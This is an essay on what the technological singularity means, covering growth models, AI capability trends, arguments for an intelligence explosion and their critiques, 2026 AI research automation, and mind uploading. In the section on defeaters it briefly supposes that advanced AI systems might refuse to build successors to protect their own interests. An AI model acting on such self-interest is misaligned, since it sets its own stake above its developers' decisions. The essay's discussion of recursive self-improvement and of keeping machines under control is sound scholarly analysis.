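Total factor productivity, economists' broad measure of technology, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. A productivity level of 100 that gains 1 each year grows by 1 percent at first, but by only half a percent once it reaches 200. If Kurzweil's law held for the whole economy, we would expect the percentage rate to rise over time,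 but on this measure it falls. Modis similarly found that an S-curve fits American output better than an exponential does. Kurzweil replied that output is not an information technology. This protects his law from such evidence, but he still has to explain how faster computing will speed up everything else.

### Hanson's jumps between steady rates

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a sequence of periods of steady growth to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. A combination of three exponentials had an average error of 1.7 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10 percent and implied infinite output in 2004.

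| Mode | When it begins to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

In the fitted model, 6.3 years is the underlying doubling time of the industrial mode. The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson attributed to the changeover from farming still being under way. On this account, growth should eventually rise to about 12 percent a year. But he also reported in IEEE Spectrum that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of a recent acceleration. A second version of the model, which adds up four exponentials, fits almost as well and gives the present mode a doubling time of 15 years.

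In the same article, he called each of these jumps a "singularity". This definition can be tested by measuring the economy's doubling time before and after the jump and the length of the transition. In the past two jumps, growth became 60 to 250 times faster, and each transition took much less time than the old economy took to double. A third jump on this pattern would therefore take less than 15 years. Jones and Hanson agree about the history and disagree only about whether to call the industrial revolution a singularity. Jones says it wasn't one because its growth rate settled down, while Hanson says it was because the rate settled at a much higher level.

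Hanson expected the next jump to bring a doubling time of between a week and a month, which fits a speed-up of 60 to 250 times from a doubling time of 6.3 years. The same speed-up from the observed 15 years would give about three weeks to three months.

These forecasts rest on two jumps, and the early output figures come from population estimates combined with an assumption about income per person. Hanson tested his models with data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the industrial transition 40 years too late, but its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right. He concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates. Unlike Kurzweil's law, they allow a long period without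 acceleration, followed by a sudden change that could not be predicted from the recent trend.

### The shape of recent AI progress

Measures of AI ability can show whether the rate of progress is constant, stepped up once or keeps rising. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon at 50 percent success has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. This speed-up appears as a real bend on a logarithmic graph, whereas on an ordinary graph each of these trends would seem to have a knee even with a constant doubling time.

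A bend could mean a single step to a faster rate or a rate that is still rising. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that systems complete 80 percent of the time. This is longer than the 89-day figure, so it gives no sign of further acceleration, although the two figures are for different levels of reliability.

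Small corrections also matter over such short periods. In March 2026, METR revised its calculations, which cut recent time horizons by up to 20 percent, or about four weeks of progress at the faster rate. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the series can't show whether growth has sped up since then.

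The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. These fits suggest that the rate of progress increased once and then stayed constant.

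Epoch's fits to the whole series are better evidence than comparisons of individual models, which depend heavily on the models chosen. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The gains between them were roughly 9.5, 11.5 and 16 points a year, which looks like continuing acceleration. The index also has no natural unit, so the straight line could be a curve on another scale.

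The evidence so far suggests that AI progress sped up around 2024 and has since continued at a roughly constant rate. This pattern resembles one of Hanson's jumps, but the rate only about doubled, and the measures are of test performance rather than the output of the whole economy.

Kurzweil's law is harder to check against these figures because his formula for computing has the growth rate rising by only about 1.2 percent a year, too little to distinguish from a constant rate in three years of data. A sudden doubling of the rate doesn't fit his smooth curve, but his formula covers the price of computing, not what AI systems can do with it. Evidence that the rate keeps rising would have to come from harder tests. For example, METR would need to find that doubling times had fallen well below 89 days on tasks that take skilled people weeks.

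## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil's law extrapolates a trend and could hold whether humans or machines did the engineering. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion is committed to a specific mechanism, recursive self-improvement, and would be wrong if human engineers built a superintelligence with little help from machines.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) calls the intelligence explosion the core sense of "singularity". He separates it from a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable results, and from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In his later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers adds that the rise in intelligence must end in superintelligence. If machines improved themselves from the level of a mouse to that of an average person within a month and then stopped, this would not be a singularity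 in his sense, even though the rise was rapid and driven by recursive self-improvement.

### Good's argument, step by step

The passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that introduced the idea is only three sentences long. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
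3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. The third needs support, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers argues that the first ultraintelligent machine is one that people can design, since they built it. As a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than any they can design, and therefore better than itself.

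The intelligence explosion argument holds only if more capable designers can produce better designs, not just the same designs sooner. A fast crossword solver finishes before a slow one, but both end up with the same grid. Similarly, if human engineers could find the best possible design given enough time, a superhuman engineer would only save time.

Good also compares the machine with one person at a time, but people design computers in large teams. A machine might outperform any single engineer and still achieve less than an industry of thousands. Its owners could run thousands of copies, but the argument would then depend on how many copies the available computers can run. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) avoid the problem by setting a higher threshold. They define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than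 biological humanity as a whole.

The largest gap is in the fourth step. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one that is 5 percent better, the third 2.5 percent, and so on without end. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large and come quickly, and the passage gives no reason to expect either.

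Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but his argument is about what would happen if such a machine existed, so the failed forecast doesn't refute it.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers restates the argument using three levels of ability. *AI* is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk, but the published paper defines them.

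The argument has three premises, each with the qualification "absent defeaters":

1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, superintelligence will exist before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a superintelligence in the year 2250 would be consistent with his conclusion. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half.

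He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He defines intelligence only by what a system can do, to avoid disputes about whether a simulated brain would really think.

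Whether the second premise is true depends on how people create AI. Some methods produce human-level intelligence but offer no obvious way to exceed it. Biological reproduction is one, since parents cannot make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Brain simulation may be another, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, in contrast, is what Chalmers calls an *extendible* method, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. It is also the method behind today's leading AI systems.

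The third premise is Good's argument. Chalmers bases it on a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. So if one generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, the next will be at least 10 percent more intelligent than that generation. A hundredfold increase takes 49 such generations. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

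### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers distinguishes *situational* defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, from *motivational* ones, such as a lack of interest or a ban. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an explosion. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that successors would threaten their interests.

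He doubts, though, that a ban could last. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then get it first.

Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial. But he admits that it is unclear whether a lack of resources counts as one. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and progress stalls because they run out of computing power. A defender could call the shortage a defeater, which would leave the argument intact. A critic could say that the systems never had the ability to build better ones, which would refute the argument. Anyone who wants to make a testable prediction would therefore need to say beforehand which shortages count as defeaters.

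### The returns to research

The proportionality thesis compares one generation of systems with the next but does not specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers addresses time separately, by assuming that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. A more recent approach is to measure the returns to research and derive the speed of the explosion from them.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of computer chips stays fixed. Software capability doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. The chips can then run twice as many AI systems doing research, which together do twice as much research each month. Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

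For capability to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of *2^(1/r)*. Each doubling of capability therefore takes *2^(1/r)* times as much work as the one before. But the researchers are now working twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

*2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

If *r* = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the researchers also work twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same. Doublings slow down if *r* is less than 1, because the work required grows faster than the workforce, and speed up if *r* is greater than 1. In the growth equation *dx/dt = a·x^p*, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so growth is hyperbolic whenever *r* is greater than 1.

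Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times | the same | 0.71 times |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 14.5 years | 12 months | 16 days |
| First ten doublings together | 53 years | 10 years | 40 months |

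With *r* = 2, the doubling times are 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. They add up to no more than 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that time. With *r* = 0.7, capability also grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Early arguments for a singularity often assumed even higher returns. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience it. Once machines do the designing, each doubling takes half as long as the last (two years, then one year, then six months), so all of them fit into four years. The formula never gives a ratio as low as one half, however large *r* is, so Yudkowsky was assuming that doublings never get harder. He later marked the essay as obsolete.

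### Why the series ends

Chips perform a finite number of operations per second, and any task takes some minimum number of operations, so the software for a fixed set of chips can improve only so far. Adding chips raises the limit, but the supply of energy and the laws of physics still impose one. Chalmers accepts this but replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of intelligence.

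If the best possible software is a million times better than the starting software, reaching it takes about 20 doublings. On the *r* = 2 curve, this happens just before month 41, and the last ten doublings take just over five weeks. *r* would probably fall as the remaining improvements ran out, and the curve would flatten into an S-shape. The improvement would be finite, but even a small part of that rise within three and a half years could count as an explosion.

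### Fast growth without acceleration

Accelerating growth can take longer to reach a given level than slowing growth. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about four and a half years, even though each is slower than the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes ten years, ten doublings take 33 years, even though each is faster than the one before.

A thousandfold rise in four and a half years is surely rapid, so the first case would count as an intelligence explosion if the definition requires only a rapid rise. If each doubling must come sooner than the last, only the second case would count. People who forecast an intelligence explosion should say which definition they mean, because evidence that *r* is below 1 would refute only the claim that each doubling will come sooner than the last.

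Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has separate inputs for how much software progress speeds up at the moment AI systems take over the research, the distance to the effective limits of software, how much less each extra researcher adds when many work in parallel, and *r*.

Davidson and Houlden's paper follows up work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson from earlier in 2025, which argued that fully automating AI research could cause an explosion through better software alone. Eth and Davidson judged from past progress in algorithms that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which means an *r* above 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last when *r* is 0.4, and 0.6 times as long when it is 3.6. They guess there is about a 60 percent chance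 of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth.

The range for *r* includes 1, so the evidence doesn't even settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. The historical data also come from human researchers whose computing power was growing quickly. Nobody has yet observed the relevant scenario, in which machines do the research and computing power stays fixed.

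### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad (2024) gives the most detailed philosophical critique in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster through several orders of magnitude. He thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence.

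His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Having machines do the research doesn't help for long, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

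That is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but an explosion can happen despite them. Even with *r* = 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more work than the one before. Progress speeds up anyway, because the workforce doubles in the meantime. The objection succeeds only if ideas get harder to find so quickly that *r* falls below 1.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests that this need not happen. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while Thorstad reports that research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold. To keep up the pace, the industry had to increase its research effort by about the same factor. The transistor count therefore doubled about 21 times while effort doubled just over four times. If effort rose steadily, cumulative effort rose about as fast, and *r* for transistor counts was roughly 5.

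The same figures affect his criticism of Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a unit of improvement takes. Bostrom derives an explosion by assuming that optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence, *I*, while recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I*², which is hyperbolic growth with *p* = 2. He supports the fall in recalcitrance with an example based on Moore's law, in which capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant optimization power.

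Thorstad rightly objects that the effort was not constant. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, but this is true only of the effort needed for each *doubling*, and Bostrom's definition concerns the effort for each *unit*. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell enormously. With an *r* of 5, *p* is 1.8 instead of 2, and growth would still be hyperbolic if better chips did proportionately more research. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mostly on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

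### Does twice the capability mean twice the research?

Thorstad cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would say has happened.

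Some of this depends on the scale, since the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic. But choosing a different scale doesn't fully answer the objection, because an explosion depends on how much research the better systems do. Twice as many AI researchers may not do twice as much useful research if many of them duplicate each other's work.

The formula can take account of this. Suppose that doubling software capability multiplies the pace of research by *2^s* instead of 2. Each doubling then takes

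*2^(1/r − s)*

times as long as the one before, and progress speeds up only if *r* times *s* is greater than 1. With the *r* of 5 from the history of chips, *s* needs to be above only 0.2. With an *r* of 1.2, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range on a logarithmic scale, *s* has to be above 0.83, so even a modest loss from duplication would prevent acceleration. This makes Thorstad's objection a serious one for software, though it doesn't show that *s* is in fact too low.

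These estimates of returns make a better case for an explosion than Chalmers's own argument for his proportionality thesis. He argues that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results, and compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad makes two objections, both of which seem right. He replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example does not show that design ability rises with intelligence.

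### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that self-improvement, like the wider economy, is limited by any essential task that can't go faster. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and it isn't plausible that all of this will become thousands of times faster overnight.

Eth and Davidson leave factories out by considering only software, but software research has bottlenecks too. Researchers test ideas by running experiments that use a lot of computing power, and training a leading model from scratch takes months. If a 100-day project consists of 90 days of human thinking and programming and 10 days of running experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would need 10 days to finish it.

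Eth and Davidson reply that researchers could get around both problems by running smaller experiments, choosing them better, or improving existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. These workarounds could plausibly help for a while, but each has limits. A small experiment is useful only if its result also holds for a large model, and checking this may take a large experiment.

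A bottleneck may also slow an explosion without preventing it. Suppose *r* = 2, the first doubling takes 12 months, and training time prevents any doubling from taking less than three months. The doubling time then reaches three months at the fifth doubling and stays there, so growth becomes exponential and no longer reaches infinity in finite time. But ten doublings still take only about 49 months, compared with 40 months without the bottleneck. A bottleneck would have to take effect early or be much more severe to prevent an explosion.

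### Does there have to be one thing called intelligence?

Good's argument seems to assume that we can put all minds on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers shows that the argument works without this assumption, as long as there is some ability *G*, such as programming, that improves a system's capacity to create systems with more of *G*. If each generation raises *G* by a factor of at least *δ*, then *n* generations raise it by a factor of at least *δⁿ*.

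The argument also needs some other ability, *H*, that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. For any level of *H*, some level of *G* must guarantee it, but *H* does not have to rise in proportion to *G*. For example, each tenfold rise in programming ability might add only a small fixed amount to scientific ability, and scientific ability would still grow without limit if programming ability did. A system that is good at programming does not have to be good at science itself, as long as it can build a system that is.

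This answers the objection that intelligence is many things, but it narrows the prediction. An explosion in programming ability might bring superhuman mathematics and leave social judgement roughly unchanged. Chalmers says it is far from obvious which abilities rise together in machines, and he finds a link to scientific ability more plausible than a link to happiness. A forecaster therefore has to name the abilities that will explode and give a reason to expect each to rise with the one that drives its own growth.

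The argument still depends on how one measures *G*, because the proportionality thesis can hold on one scale and fail on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers responds that the scale has to fit people's ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. A more precise measure is how much work of a given quality the same chips can do, but it doesn't cover work that no earlier system could do.

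### Evidence from AI research in 2026

These calculations assume that machines do all AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic reported the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share, which the company calls its R&D Automation Index, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable.

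Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of work, which is unsurprising at this level of automation. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, at least half of the work would have to take no time.

Estimates of how much AI contributes to its own development depend heavily on the measure used. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, but writing most of the code is evidently far from leading most of the research.

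OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, published the same month, Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

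In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but if they are typical, the bottleneck is judging what a result shows, and faster programming won't remove it.

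Some researchers expect this to change soon. A September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, considers how quickly AI might take over AI research. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, the paper says that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI systems would be carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

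These findings are about how much of the research machines do, and they leave *r* and *s* unknown. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still find that *r* is 0.7, in which case it would get a large one-off increase in speed, and each doubling after that would take longer than the last. To find out whether progress was accelerating, the laboratory would have to time several doublings in a row while holding its computing power fixed or correcting for its growth. If the doublings took longer and longer, the claim of an accelerating explosion would be false for that period, while shorter and shorter doublings would be the first direct evidence for it.

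Some defenders of the singularity now make a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, describes the hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. That requires neither superintelligence nor growth through several orders of magnitude, which is what Thorstad attacks. This weaker hypothesis could be true even if his arguments are sound.

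### What the definition leaves open

Someone can predict an intelligence explosion without believing that anything will become infinite. Chalmers counts a rise in intelligence that stops at a physical limit as an explosion.

The definition also doesn't commit its proponents to a date. The value of *r* determines how long each doubling takes relative to the last, but not when machines will take over the research or how long the first doubling will take. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021, and the failure of that prediction is very weak evidence about whether the feedback would work once it began.

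An intelligence explosion also does not have to be unpredictable. The table of doubling times is a prediction, and someone who knew *r*, *s* and the distance to the limits could forecast the growth of software capability quite well. Good's statement that an intelligence explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable" way is a further claim about its effects.

The definition covers only how machine intelligence would grow, so its proponents can disagree about whether the outcome would help or harm humanity. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers lists an end to disease and poverty among the possible results, along with an end to the human race. According to Thorstad,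 Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring the singularity about as soon as possible, and later became known for arguing that it could destroy humanity. He could change his mind about the outcome and still believe in an intelligence explosion.

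## The singularity as the arrival of minds greater than human

An intelligence explosion, as Chalmers uses the term, has to end in superintelligence, but superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" (quoted by Sandberg). By this definition, the singularity has happened as soon as one such mind exists, however slowly people developed it and whatever it does next.

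Other writers also specify what kind of mind it will be. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, the physicist Robert Logan thinks the mind would have to be conscious, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin belongs to a tradition that expects humanity to join into a larger whole.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his NASA symposium essay, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. All four fit the institute's wording because each depends on technology. Only the route through computers alone requires a wholly artificial mind. The other three link individuals to computers, link people and computers in networks, or improve human brains.

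Vinge thought that improving people, or "intelligence amplification", was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested letting people and computers play chess as teams. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying just 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but he doubted that inserting a grid of electrodes into a developed brain would add to its existing pathways. He therefore proposed connecting computers to the brains of animal embryos while those brains were still forming.

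Hutter thinks drugs and genetic engineering probably can't produce a singularity because biology limits brains. But he uses "singularity" to mean growth without end, and Vinge's threshold is much lower. A drug that made the cleverest living person slightly cleverer would create a greater-than-human mind, if "human" means everyone who has lived so far. Few people would call that a singularity, so the definition needs a margin, such as Chalmers's requirement that a superintelligence be as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse.

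This definition also requires a fixed human level. If enhanced people count as human, enhancement raises the level a mind has to exceed, and nobody can become superhuman by that route. Tools cause a similar problem. In 1993 Vinge wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test, yet he placed the singularity in the future. For him, a link to a computer counts only if it is so "intimate" that the user may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. But a person who reads an answer off a screen and a person who receives it through an implant give the same answer, so no test of performance can distinguish them. Anyone who counts only the implant therefore needs a theory of where a person's mind ends.

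*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) objects to putting numbers on intelligence at all. It asks whether a creature a thousand times less intelligent than an average person would be a lizard or an insect. There is no obvious way to decide, but the institute's definition needs only a ranking. Ranking a machine above people is easy if it is better at everything and hard if it is better at some things and worse at others. Requiring it to be better at literally everything would be too strict, however, because a careful person already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better.

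The institute's definition makes no claim about consciousness or personal identity. A machine that was smarter than everyone but felt nothing would qualify, and people would not have to change. Vinge is less clear about consciousness. He writes of computers that are "awake" and of "self-aware machines", and says the singularity might never come if the philosopher John Searle's critique of machine minds is right. Searle argued that a program could behave as if it understood a language without understanding anything. His argument would rule out Vinge's singularity only if "awake" means more than highly capable.

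### Overtaking at a steady pace

In Sandberg's linear takeover model, which he bases on a sketch by Yudkowsky, people stay at a fixed level while machines gain a fixed number of points a year. Suppose the average person is at 100, nearly everyone falls between 90 and 110, and machines start at 0 and gain 2 points a year. The machines reach 90 in year 45, 100 in year 50 and 110 in year 55. Their rate of gain doesn't change when they pass the average person.

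People living through this might still experience it as a sudden jump. Sandberg suggests that we notice differences between minds much more easily when they are near our own level than when they are far below it. He models how intelligent a machine seems as an exponential function of how intelligent it is. If every 10 points multiply its apparent intelligence by 2.72, a machine that is halfway to the average person's level in year 25 seems less than 1 percent as intelligent as that person. In year 45 it seems 37 percent as intelligent, and ten years later 272 percent. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer, "Yes, but only briefly", to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

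Machines pass the average person in year 50 on both scales, so a forecaster who defines the singularity by a threshold doesn't have to choose between them.

The model does assume that people stand still. If better education or implants raise the human average by *c* points a year, machines catch up at

*t = (X − a)/(b − c)*

With *c* = 0.5, this happens in year 67 instead of year 50, and if people gain 2 points a year or more, it never happens. But people who improve at these rates soon exceed the old human range. At half a point a year, the average person reaches 110 after 20 years, so someone who accepts Vinge's human routes and keeps the original scale could date the singularity long before the machines catch up.

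### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to share in the expansion of intelligence. According to an archived overview, *Technological singularity*, he dates the singularity to when computer-based intelligence significantly exceeds all human brainpower combined, and says that earlier advances don't count because they don't bring "a profound expansion of our intelligence". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting people to become funnier, sexier and better at music, and to "live as long as we want". If machines became a billion times more capable and people were left behind, the institute's definition would be met but Kurzweil's forecast would be wrong.

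This commits him to the view that people who merge with machines remain the same people afterwards. If an implant makes a person's total capacity a billion times greater while her brain stays the same, her brain supplies a billionth of the total. Hutter expects the artificial part of an augmented mind to grow until the biological part is superfluous.

In *Mind Uploading*, a chapter taken from his 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) thinks that people who want to keep up with machines will probably have to leave their biological brains behind and move their minds to computers, which he calls uploading. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024) uses the word "posthuman" for beings so enhanced that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards".

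Chalmers describes three kinds of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the result into a simulation. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves it intact, which would require a far finer scanner than any he expected soon.

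Chalmers argues that an upload would be conscious by imagining that a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts. If every new part does exactly what the old neuron did, the person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers finds it implausible that replacing a single neuron would make her consciousness vanish. He also finds it implausible that her consciousness would fade bit by bit, because she would then go on describing vivid colours while seeing only grey. He concludes that it would remain throughout. The argument depends on the assumptions that artificial parts can reproduce everything that matters in a neuron's behaviour, and that a person who reasons normally can't be so badly wrong about her own experience. A philosopher who thinks consciousness requires biology can reject the second assumption, and Chalmers admits that fading is logically possible.

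Even a conscious upload might be a different person. An identical twin with an exact copy of your brain would have the same kind of experiences as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival wouldn't keep you alive. Chalmers gives one argument that uploading is death and another that it is survival:

- Suppose that technicians upload Dave without harming his brain. The biological Dave keeps his house and his friends, and most people would call the digital one a copy. If the digital Dave isn't Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave.
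- Suppose instead that technicians replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month. No single step seems to kill him, so after 100 months he should still be Dave. The same should hold if the process takes hours, or seconds, or happens all at once.

At least one of these arguments must be wrong. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the copying argument is that Dave splits and survives in both versions. He thinks the best reply to the gradual argument is that the intermediate stages preserve Dave's identity, much as a ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one but not if someone builds a duplicate from scratch. A pessimist can also reverse the gradual argument and conclude that if instant uploading is death and speed makes no difference, gradual uploading is a slow death. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking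 that they could also survive destructive uploading, but would hesitate before trying it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive a machine that destroys them and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent the view that the person dies. Among those who base identity on psychological continuity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who base it on the brain or body.

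Every technology Kurzweil predicts could therefore work without letting people live as long as they want. No experiment would reveal this failure, since an upload would say it was the original person whether or not it was. A forecaster could instead predict that by 2045 computers will run minds with the memories and characters of living people, and that these minds will outperform anyone with only a brain. Observers could check that prediction, but it doesn't promise that anyone will survive.

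Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to keep growing. He wondered how much fellow feeling it could have for the person it once was. Chalmers considers it reasonable to think that the original person survives even a complete redesign, provided the changes are gradual and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last.

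### Does the mind have to be conscious?

In a 2017 essay reprinted in *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga 2020), Logan takes the singularity to be the point at which computers exceed human intelligence. He argues that a computer could do this only if it were conscious and aware of what it knows, which he thinks is impossible. In his view, being aware of one's thoughts means listening to one's own inner speech, which requires language. Language grows out of a desire to communicate, and that desire requires emotions, which only living things have. He concludes that the singularity is "a pipe dream". He also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who found that emotion is part of normal human reasoning and decision-making.

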